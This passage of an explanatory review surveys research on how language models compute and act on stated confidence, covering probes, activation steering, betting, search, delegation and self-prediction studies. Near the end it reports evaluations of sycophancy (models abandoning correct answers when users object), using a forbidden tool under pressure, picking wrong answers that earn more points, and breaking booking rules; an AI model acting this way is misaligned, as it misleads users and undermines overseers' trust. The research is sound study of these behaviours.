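*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* interprets the stored state as an evaluation of answer quality, meaning how well the answer fits the question, rather than a copy of the answer's probability. It bases this on the finding that the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained much more. Random noise in the ratings can't account for the 8.4% figure, because ratings of the same answers in two separate runs correlated at 0.63, enough for one run to explain about 40% of the variation in the other.

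Kumaran later examined the same point in the text for signs of the decision to commit or abstain. The experiment recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations at the token right after each of 2,000 SimpleQA answers, before any mention of abstaining. One probe learned to predict whether the answer was correct, and another whether the model would later withhold it. Kumaran tested both on answers left out of their training, and repeated the analysis in Gemma 3 27B. These are the best AUROCs at any layer:

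| Model and position | Later decision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, end of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4, just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, just after the answer | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The first row is a control. If the model were cautious only because of the question, activations at the end of the question should predict the decision about as well as activations after the answer. They did much worse, so most of the signal arises later. However, the control token also comes before the answer options, so some of the increase may come from reading the options rather than settling on an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* suggests this is at least partly true. In Gemma 3, activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in log-probability confidence,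 while activations at the end of the question explained almost none of either.

For Gemma 4, Kumaran also predicted the decision from the two stated ratings and log-probability confidence combined, with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.94 from the activations. The activations after the answer therefore contain information about the coming decision that the three confidence measures don't fully capture.

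A probe measures its property along a direction in the space of activations. Two probes' directions are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the decision and correctness probes in Gemma 4 was −0.01, so moving the activations along one probe's direction would hardly change the other's reading.

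It is not surprising that Gemma 4's two directions are nearly perpendicular, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always are. Gemma 4's decisions to withhold answers also had little to do with correctness, since it withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Gemma 3 is a better test because its decisions were more closely related to correctness. It withheld 62% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and its two directions were still nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.03.

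When Kumaran placed all 2,000 Gemma 4 answers along the decision direction, they fell into two clusters with few cases in between. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3%. Gemma 3's answers also formed two clusters that roughly matched its decisions. Kumaran concludes that the model has something close to a yes-or-no commitment before it is told it can abstain. But Kumaran trained the probe to separate kept answers from withheld ones, so we should expect some separation along its direction, and the AUROC on unseen answers is better evidence.

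### Steering the decision to abstain

In Gemma 3, probes could read confidence even from the control token after the line break, where steering had no effect. Researchers therefore have to change an internal state to show that it affects the decision.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did this as part of a four-phase study. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and the researchers measured their confidence. The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time and answered 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its log-probability confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would skip. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, the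 ease of finding relevant facts on Wikipedia, or the question's wording and topic.

The third phase steered Gemma 3 towards low or high confidence. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, so the extra answers were somewhat less accurate.

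This is a large effect, but the choice of direction explains part of it. The researchers built the direction by comparing trials in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with trials in which it preferred that answer only slightly. Adding that direction should make the model prefer answering almost by construction. They also estimated that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option here, so moving enough probability away from "abstain" is the same as not abstaining. We therefore can't learn much from the estimate about what caused the probability to move.

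In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

threshold = 1.80 × log-probability confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so the model withheld half of such answers even when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure. Solving the formula for a threshold of 70% gives a confidence of about 93%. A library that told GPT-4o to answer only when at least 70% sure would thus get a much stricter filter than it asked for. Other models weighted their confidence differently, and only DeepSeek weighted it about as heavily as the threshold.

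Because the steering direction came from log-probabilities, the third phase says little about stated confidence. Kumaran addressed this in Gemma 4 by building one direction from the 100 answers with the highest stated ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and another in the same way from log-probability confidence. The two directions overlapped, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran subtracted the overlap:

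specific part = **v** − (**v** · **u**) **u**,

where **v** is the stated-confidence direction and **u** is the log-probability direction scaled to length 1. Suppose **u** points due east and **v** points mostly north but slightly east. The formula removes the eastward part and leaves a direction that points due north.

Adding the part specific to the model's confidence ratings changed how often the model abstained. Pushing towards low confidence made it abstain more. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. So something that accompanies high and low ratings, and that log-probability confidence doesn't capture, can influence the decision to abstain. The part specific to log-probability confidence also influenced abstention.

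Kumaran did not repeat this in Gemma 3, where the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80. The subtraction leaves a fraction of a direction's squared length equal to 1 minus the squared cosine. This was 77% to 88% in Gemma 4 but would be only 36% in Gemma 3, so any effect of the remainder would be hard to attribute to stated confidence. The causal evidence for a signal specific to stated confidence therefore comes only from Gemma 4.

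Kumaran also took the direction from the token after the answer but added it at the last token of the abstention prompt, where the model makes its choice. This shows that the decision responds to such a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction normally comes from the state stored after the answer. A more direct test would be to alter the stored state itself and check whether the rating and the later decision both change.

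### An evaluation of the answer or a readiness to commit

The March paper on storage describes the model's state just after the answer as an evaluation of the answer's quality, while Kumaran's June paper describes it as readiness to commit. Their results don't conflict. The storage experiments never let the model withdraw an answer, so they could not have shown whether the state was a readiness to commit. They showed that it contains more than log-probabilities, which would also be true of a readiness to commit.

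The gap between 0.94 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness doesn't settle the matter either. Correctness is a fact about the world, and a probe can't extract information the model doesn't contain. The decision depends on the model itself, so an internal evaluation of quality with a cut-off would also predict the decision much better than it predicts correctness.

Neuroscientists distinguish between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same evidence that produced the choice. If that evidence leads someone to a wrong choice, it also makes them confident, and they have no other information that could reveal the mistake. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that draws on partly different information, such as how easily the answer came to mind. People can then detect their own errors,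 as when a typist feels that a finger has hit the wrong key before looking at the screen.

Log-probability confidence resembles first-order confidence, because it comes from the same probabilities that select the answer. Both papers treat stated confidence as closer to second-order, so the distinction alone can't decide between them. If a separate evaluation of the answer adds information about its quality, stated confidence should catch some errors that log-probabilities miss. The models that answered without reasoning show little sign of this. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence added almost nothing to the prediction of correctness. In the storage experiments, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for log-probabilities.

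The information that stated confidence does add helps predict the decision. This could be because stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit, or because it reflects an evaluation that relies on a poor guide to quality, such as plausibility. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying how much harm a mistake would do. The prompt might open by warning that a wrong answer will seriously harm the user, or by stating that it will do no harm, and then give the same question and answer, such as 1903 for Curie's second Nobel Prize. The warning should reduce a readiness to commit but not change a judgment of whether 1903 is the right year. It would have to come before the answer, because later text can't affect the state stored at the answer.

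The state stored just after the answer can't be a final decision about whether to withhold it. How many answers a model withholds depends heavily on the wording of the abstention prompt, which comes after the answer, so the stored state would be the same whichever wording followed. At most, the state could rank answers by how likely the model is to withhold them, and the later prompt would determine how many it withholds. One could test this by training a probe on the state to predict decisions made under one prompt, then checking whether it also ranks decisions made under another.

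### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, present evidence that models sometimes have better information about their likely correctness than their stated confidence conveys. They studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the share of correct answers served as its accuracy on that question. They then used a probe to predict this accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. In Qwen, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.80.

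This is a stronger signal than Kumaran's correctness probe found, but Miao and Ungar's task is probably easier. They predicted how often a model gets a question right, which depends heavily on how hard the question is, while Kumaran predicted whether one particular choice was correct, on questions with deliberately similar wrong options.

Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict stated confidence. The model rated its chance of solving each problem without attempting it. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the accuracy probe's, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Chance alone could produce this, and one pair of directions might miss an overlap elsewhere, so they also found ten directions for each quantity and removed each set from the activations in turn. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the ten accuracy directions, and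 a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% without the ten confidence directions. Each probe lost almost all its explanatory power when they removed its own quantity's ten directions. The two kinds of information therefore seem largely separate, at least in these small models.

The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions changes with the prompt. To compare them, Miao and Ungar used a simpler method, taking the difference between average activations in high and low cases. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution,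 and the activations came from the end of the prompt. The model hadn't yet written any reasoning, so the effect must come from how it processed the combined request.

They then used the accuracy signal to correct the ratings in two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the question. Then steering moves the stated confidence to match that estimate. To choose the steering strength, they measured the model's average rating at many strengths. On the MATH benchmark, for example, Mistral's average rating was 65% without steering and 51% at a strength of −0.5, so if the probe estimated a 51% chance of success, the method would steer at about −0.5.

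The table gives results on MATH. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping questions by confidence. Error per question is the same gap averaged over individual questions. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Calibration error, before → after | Error per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
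| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

These are large improvements, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to put it into their ratings. However, the corrected rating is the probe's estimate, which steering makes the model repeat. A library with access to its model's activations could train such a probe on questions with known answers and use its estimate instead of asking the model for a rating. The estimate would apply to the question, not to a particular answer, because the probe takes its reading before the model answers. The library might learn from it that its model often gets Nobel Prize dates wrong, but the estimate would be the same whether the model then said 1903 or 1911.

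## Checking stated confidence against bets, searches and changed answers

Kumaran's experiments covered one decision, whether a model keeps or withdraws an answer. If stated confidence measures action tendencies in general, it should predict other actions too. A model that gives an event an 80% chance should bet on it at even odds, and one that is 30% sure of an answer should look it up if it can. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on bets, searches and challenges from users. They call the mismatches they found an action–belief gap.

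### Bets

The models first forecast the answers to 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A separate prompt then gave them an imaginary $100 to bet, with the site's probability presented as the market price.

The right side to bet on depends on how the forecast compares with the price. Suppose the market puts Yes at 25% and the model puts it at 40%. The model should bet on Yes, even though it thinks No is likelier, because Yes is underpriced. If only expected winnings matter, it should stake the whole $100. If it has logarithmic utility, which penalises large losses more heavily, the share of its money to put on Yes is

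(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

where *p* is its forecast and *m* is the market price. Here that gives 20%, or $20. Pal and colleagues scored each bet by its distance from the best one, from 0 to 200. A model that should put $20 on Yes but puts $30 on No scores 50.

They first checked whether the models could do the task by offering them bets on a fair coin at prices that didn't match its even odds. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash always placed exactly the best bet. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, chose the right side in only two of four cases.

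The models did much worse on the real questions. In every condition, each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been. But the bets weren't random, since the sides a model chose under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of about 0.9.

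The models might have revised their forecasts after seeing the market price, but moving part of the way towards the price would only make a bet smaller, not change its side. A bigger worry is that some models may have bet on whichever outcome they thought likelier, regardless of the price. In the example above, that means betting on No. The coin check can't detect this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. These models would still be using their forecasts to choose their bets, but with a bad rule.

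### Searches

For the search test, the models answered 400 trivia questions and gave their confidence. In a separate conversation, they saw each question again with a search tool that would return reliable answers, to use only if they were unsure.

People can reasonably disagree about how unsure one must be before searching, so Pal and colleagues required only that a model search less as its confidence rises. They sorted each model's questions into ten groups by confidence, found the share of each group it answered without searching, and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and that share. A correlation of 1 means the share rises with every step up in confidence, and −1 means it falls with every step.

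Most scores were positive but well short of 1. For Mistral Small, stated confidence had almost no relation to searching, and the same was true of log-probability confidence for Llama 3.1 8B. The score depends only on order, so a model that searched on nearly every question could get a low score from tiny differences between groups.

In tasks that take many searches, the timing of a confidence rating also matters. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' final stated confidence with their average over the first 70% of the task. The final rating was 15 points higher than that average in runs that ended in a correct answer and 6 points lower in runs that didn't. Early ratings seem to describe the agent's current line of search, which it may later abandon.

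### Changed answers

In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep the answers it is more confident in. The researchers scored this test like the search test, but used the share of answers the model kept instead of the share it answered without searching.

This test used two measures of confidence in place of stated confidence. Log-probability confidence came from the model's probabilities for "T" and "F" when asked whether its answer was true. Sampling confidence was the share of 100 new answers that agreed with the original, and Pal and colleagues calculated it only for the three open models. The scores below cover four sets of questions, on code, facts, science and arithmetic.

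| Model | Log-probability, average | Log-probability, lowest to highest set | Sampling, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.96 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.90 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.22 to 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.74 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.75 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | −0.47 to 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | −0.89 to 0.99 | 0.59 |

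The GPT models, which did badly at betting, were the most consistent here. Llama scored −0.89 on SimpleQA's factual questions, which means it tended to give up the answers it was more confident in and defend the others. On arithmetic, it scored 0.99. Consistency therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and task, and a good score on one kind of action doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

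Good calibration didn't guarantee consistency either. The correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged only 0.17 across the tests, though this figure is rough because it is based on seven models. Pal and colleagues also report that stated confidence was far better calibrated than log-probability confidence but had the lowest average consistency of the three measures, at 0.36, compared with 0.47 for log-probability confidence and 0.61 for sampling. These averages come from different tests, so the ranking is misleading. The stated confidence average comes from bets and searches, while the sampling average comes only from the three open models' responses to challenges.

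### Recognising the need for a tool and calling it

A model might search at the wrong times because it misjudges what it knows, or because it judges correctly but doesn't act on the judgment. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to separate the two. They had four small models attempt each problem ten times without tools. If a model failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that problem. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, and recorded whether each model called the tool.

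| Model | Arithmetic: needed but not called | Arithmetic: called but not needed | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

The totals count both kinds of mismatch equally, but a needless call to a free calculator does no harm. Qwen3 8B's 41.7% comes mostly from such calls, while Llama 3.2 3B often skipped the calculator on sums it couldn't reliably do.

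Cheng and colleagues trained two probes to find where the failure occurs, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token before the reply. In most mismatches between need and action, the first probe was right about the need. They conclude that the failure lies mainly between recognising the need and acting on it, and call this a knowing–doing gap.

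But the first probe might be detecting the length of a sum, which the model may never use to judge its own ability. The probe did work better on arithmetic, where hard problems look different from easy ones, than on TruthfulQA. Steering along the calling direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions, which shows that this direction influences calls. Cheng and colleagues have no such causal evidence for the need direction.

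Outside software can still use this information. Forcing or blocking calls according to the first probe reduced mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3 8B. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) gets a similar benefit without a probe. Its software uses a model's judgments from before and after solving a problem to decide when to retry or stop, which improves results without further training.

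Cheng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each problem needed a tool, then had them solve it in the same conversation. The yes-or-no replies predicted the real need poorly, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. But they matched the model's next action in 80% to 98% of cases, which looks like strong support for the action-tendency account.

However, the match depends heavily on the model being asked first. Asking changed 49.3% of Qwen3 8B's arithmetic decisions. Its replies disagreed with its next action only 2.1% of the time, so they must have disagreed with what it did when nobody asked on 47% to 51% of the problems, which made them no better than a coin toss at predicting its ordinary behaviour.

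Even a statement that the model didn't choose can change its actions. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning, then let it continue. Across nine open models and two tasks, the doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. These changes had little to do with the models' ability, since a median of 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, only 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

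### Beliefs about a maze and a chessboard

The next two experiments concern beliefs about a model's surroundings rather than its own ability. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze made of text. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The gap for a move is then

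gap = value of the best available move − value of the move it made,

with both values averaged over the positions the probes consider possible. If going up is worth 0.8 and the model goes left, worth 0.5, the gap is 0.3.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning brings moves closer to beliefs, and that some failures arise in turning available information into an action. However, they fitted the values separately for each condition, and these predicted only 29% of moves on new positions before reasoning and 45% after. Part of the drop in the gap could therefore come from measuring the model's preferences better after it had reasoned.

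The model's reports about the maze explained few of its changes of mind. In the decisions where the researchers also collected reports, the model's preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its reports was correct. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it chose and walked into it anyway. The reports came from separate queries, so they may have included information that the model didn't use when it chose its move.

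Appending a sentence that endorsed the model's second-choice move made it switch to that move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it strongly preferred its first choice. Adding a direction associated with the second-choice move to the model's activations made it switch in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random direction. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues could easily change tool calls by steering, so the two studies don't point to a single faulty step inside models.

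*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a form of chess in which either player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model gave its move and, in the same reply, its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least about a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. Other models were right more often, from 2 of 14 captures for GPT-5 mini to 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these samples were very small.

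A correct capture ends the game, so each game can contain only one, but it can contain many wrong captures. The task was also close to impossible. Once the rules no longer fixed which piece was royal, none of the methods Joshi tried did reliably better than treating the remaining pieces as equally likely. A well-calibrated player would therefore have given low probabilities, so Flash-Lite's high ones were still badly wrong.

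In those 62 cases, the action agreed with the stated belief, but the belief was false in all but one. To test whether beliefs predict captures, Joshi looked at 91 captures made when the model had named at least two candidates for the royal piece. Only 24 of them (26%) took a named piece, no more than the roughly 29% expected by chance. If the stated probabilities reflected what the model was about to do, they should have predicted its captures better than chance, especially when both appeared in the same reply. Taking another piece isn't irrational, though, since players also capture for tactical reasons.

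### Inferring self-knowledge from delegation

The opposite approach is to infer what a model knows about its ability from its choices rather than its reports. But some questions look hard to everyone, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on such questions can make a model more reliable without any self-knowledge. For example, a library's model might pass questions about obscure song lengths to a librarian just because they look obscure.

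*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a delegation game. The model first takes a test that shows which questions it can answer. In the game, it sees a teammate's results on 50 other questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many answers right as possible.

Ackerman then measured the correlation between the model's choices and its earlier test results after removing what surface features could predict. These features included topic, question length, human difficulty ratings where available and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. If the remaining correlation is positive, the choices reflect something about the model's ability that these features don't capture.

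Many models had a positive correlation, but the highest was only 0.3. That maximum rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced test results with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options. Entropy gives a fairer test of whether a model uses its own uncertainty, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer.

Delegation might also follow uncertainty because of the answer format. If the model chooses between four answer letters and a letter for delegating, the delegating letter can be the most probable just because no answer letter has a high probability. In a control version, the model first chose only whether to answer, and was shown the question again if it chose to answer. The relation between delegation and entropy was weaker in this version but generally remained.

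Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, stated confidence was more closely related to surface features than delegation was, and less closely related to entropy. This gives some support to the generic account, since these ratings partly reflect how hard a question looks to anyone.

Delegation reflected more than self-knowledge. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little. So a model can have a useful sense of which questions it is more likely to get wrong and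 still delegate too many or too few.

If a model's confidence ratings and its choices draw on the same internal estimate, training one should improve the other. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to two kinds of report, rating confidence on one question and picking which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tested the same idea across reports and actions in Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model only on whether to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence, judged against its uncertainty when it simply answered the question. Altering related directions in the model's activations also changed its stated confidence while largely preserving accuracy.

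This is good evidence that the rating and the choice to delegate are linked, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because models also tend to be uncertain about questions that look hard. The training may have taught Llama to recognise such questions better, which would improve both its delegation and its ratings. Training it on labels based on another model's mistakes would test this. If that helped just as much, what Llama had learned would not be specific to its own ability.

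### What this means for the action-tendency account

Stated confidence best predicts a model's choices about its own answer, such as whether to keep it. For most models, it moderately predicts whether they will search. It poorly predicts which side of a market a model will bet on, and Flash-Lite's stated beliefs predicted its captures no better than chance. It is still unclear whether stated confidence predicts which answers a model will give up when challenged, because Pal and colleagues used other measures to study that.

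These results count against the broad version of the action-tendency account. If a model's stated probability only reflected what it was disposed to do, a model that gave Yes a higher chance than the market did would not regularly bet on No. The descriptive account fits such bets more easily, because a model might honestly estimate a probability and then fail to use it.

The results are still consistent with a narrower version of the claim, in which stated confidence tracks how ready the model is to stand by the answer it is rating. They are also consistent with the rival explanation, that the rating and the decision both depend on how plausible the answer seems. Either would fit the weaker results for bets and captures, since whether to bet also depends on the price, and whether to capture a piece also depends on where the other pieces are.

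## Checking whether a model's predictions of its conduct are about that model

A model can predict its own conduct, for example how often it will drop a correct answer when a reader objects. We can check whether the prediction is accurate by watching what the model does, but its accuracy doesn't show that the prediction is about that model in particular.

Suppose the library's model predicts that it will back down from 10% of its correct answers about arithmetic and 40% of those about moral philosophy, and the prediction is almost exactly right. If nearly every assistant backs down more readily on moral philosophy, anyone who knew that could have made much the same prediction without asking the model. To find out whether the prediction reflects anything particular to this model, we need to compare it with an outsider's prediction.

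The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison for people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, women read a long file about an applicant for a crisis counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then reported how much each detail had influenced each judgment. The experimenters measured the true influence by comparing groups that read different versions of the file. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed from one-line descriptions how each detail would affect their judgments.

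For the intelligence judgment, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98, so the readers' accuracy is not good evidence of self-knowledge. For the other three judgments, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common theories about what sways people, such as the belief that good grades make someone seem intelligent, which was correct in this case. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

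These correlations are rough because each covers only five details, and averaging over readers could hide what an individual knew about her own judgment. Nisbett and Wilson also suggested a version of the control that needs no second group. Researchers can ask stockbrokers how the average stockbroker weighs the evidence, then check whether those answers predict the stockbrokers' own choices as accurately as their self-reports do.

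### Models that predict their own next answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported the first strong positive result for language models with an outside predictor as the control. They asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give, because a model asked for the answer itself could simply give it. For example, a model might see the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to predict the second letter of the country it would name next. If it would name Togo, the right prediction is "o". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

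Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common result would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. As a control, they fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

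| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. General ability can't explain this, because GPT-4o is the stronger model overall but still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did. More examples of Llama's behavior wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

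In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions. This changed how it answered. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

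### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use what the researchers call self-simulation, working out what they would answer and then identifying the requested property of that answer. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". Both steps would have to happen in a single forward pass, the run through the model's layers that produces one token.

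On this explanation, the report is a readout of the coming action, much as in the action-tendency account. It would also meet the definition of introspection used here, because the same state would produce both the answer and the report. But the model wouldn't need any opinion about what kind of model it is. The report also wouldn't be of much practical use because, as Binder and colleagues admit, one could just run the prompt and look at the answer.

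The pattern of successes and failures fits self-simulation fairly well. After training, Llama's predicted probabilities for the second letter of an animal it would name were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for an outsider. The training examples showed only its most likely answers, so it must have got the probabilities of other answers from somewhere else. But models could not beat the guessing baseline when the answer was too long to compute in one pass, as when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

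The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to the library than second letters do. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Similarity between models may explain Binder and colleagues' positive result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other researchers' argument that models predict similar models better, and that a model predicts itself best because it is most similar to itself. The paper accepts that a model's own learned concepts give it an advantage in predicting itself, but not that the results demonstrate explicit awareness of its own processing. If self-simulation is the mechanism, a near-copy should predict the model almost as well, because it would compute almost the same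 answer. GPT-4o and Llama aren't near-copies, so Binder and colleagues' comparison can't rule out the similarity explanation.

A later test found no advantage in self-prediction, even between different models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their own behaviour would change under altered conditions. Each model did equally well when trained on the same claims about the other. The paper notes that earlier results on whether hints change a model's answer disagree, since Binder and colleagues found no privileged access and a 2026 study found some.

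### Nine evaluations and a question about AI agents in general

An overseer usually cares more about how often a model will do something across many situations than about its next word. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of such rates on nine evaluations. They list twelve models from six companies, although three appear twice, with and without reasoning.

In their sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model answers multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and after each answer the user insists that another option is right. The sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. Good predictions should be highest for the subjects where this happens most, so the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

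When asked how many times in 100 it would change its answer, Llama 3.3 70B replied 0 for every subject. A constant prediction can't rank the subjects, so it scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar then showed Llama the actual questions, including the user's objection, and had it predict its response to each one. The averages of these predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The other models' average rates, which don't require asking Llama anything, correlated with its behaviour at +0.37. With only 23 subjects, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the case for the generic account depends on the pooled results.

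The table gives the average correlations across models. "Exact items" means the model saw the test questions or, in long tasks, the opening situation.

| Evaluation | About itself, description only | About itself, exact items | About AI agents in general, exact items | Other models about themselves, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias by applicants' demographics | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
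| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Accuracy by academic subject | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| Picking wrong answers that earn more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Breaking an airline's booking rules | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
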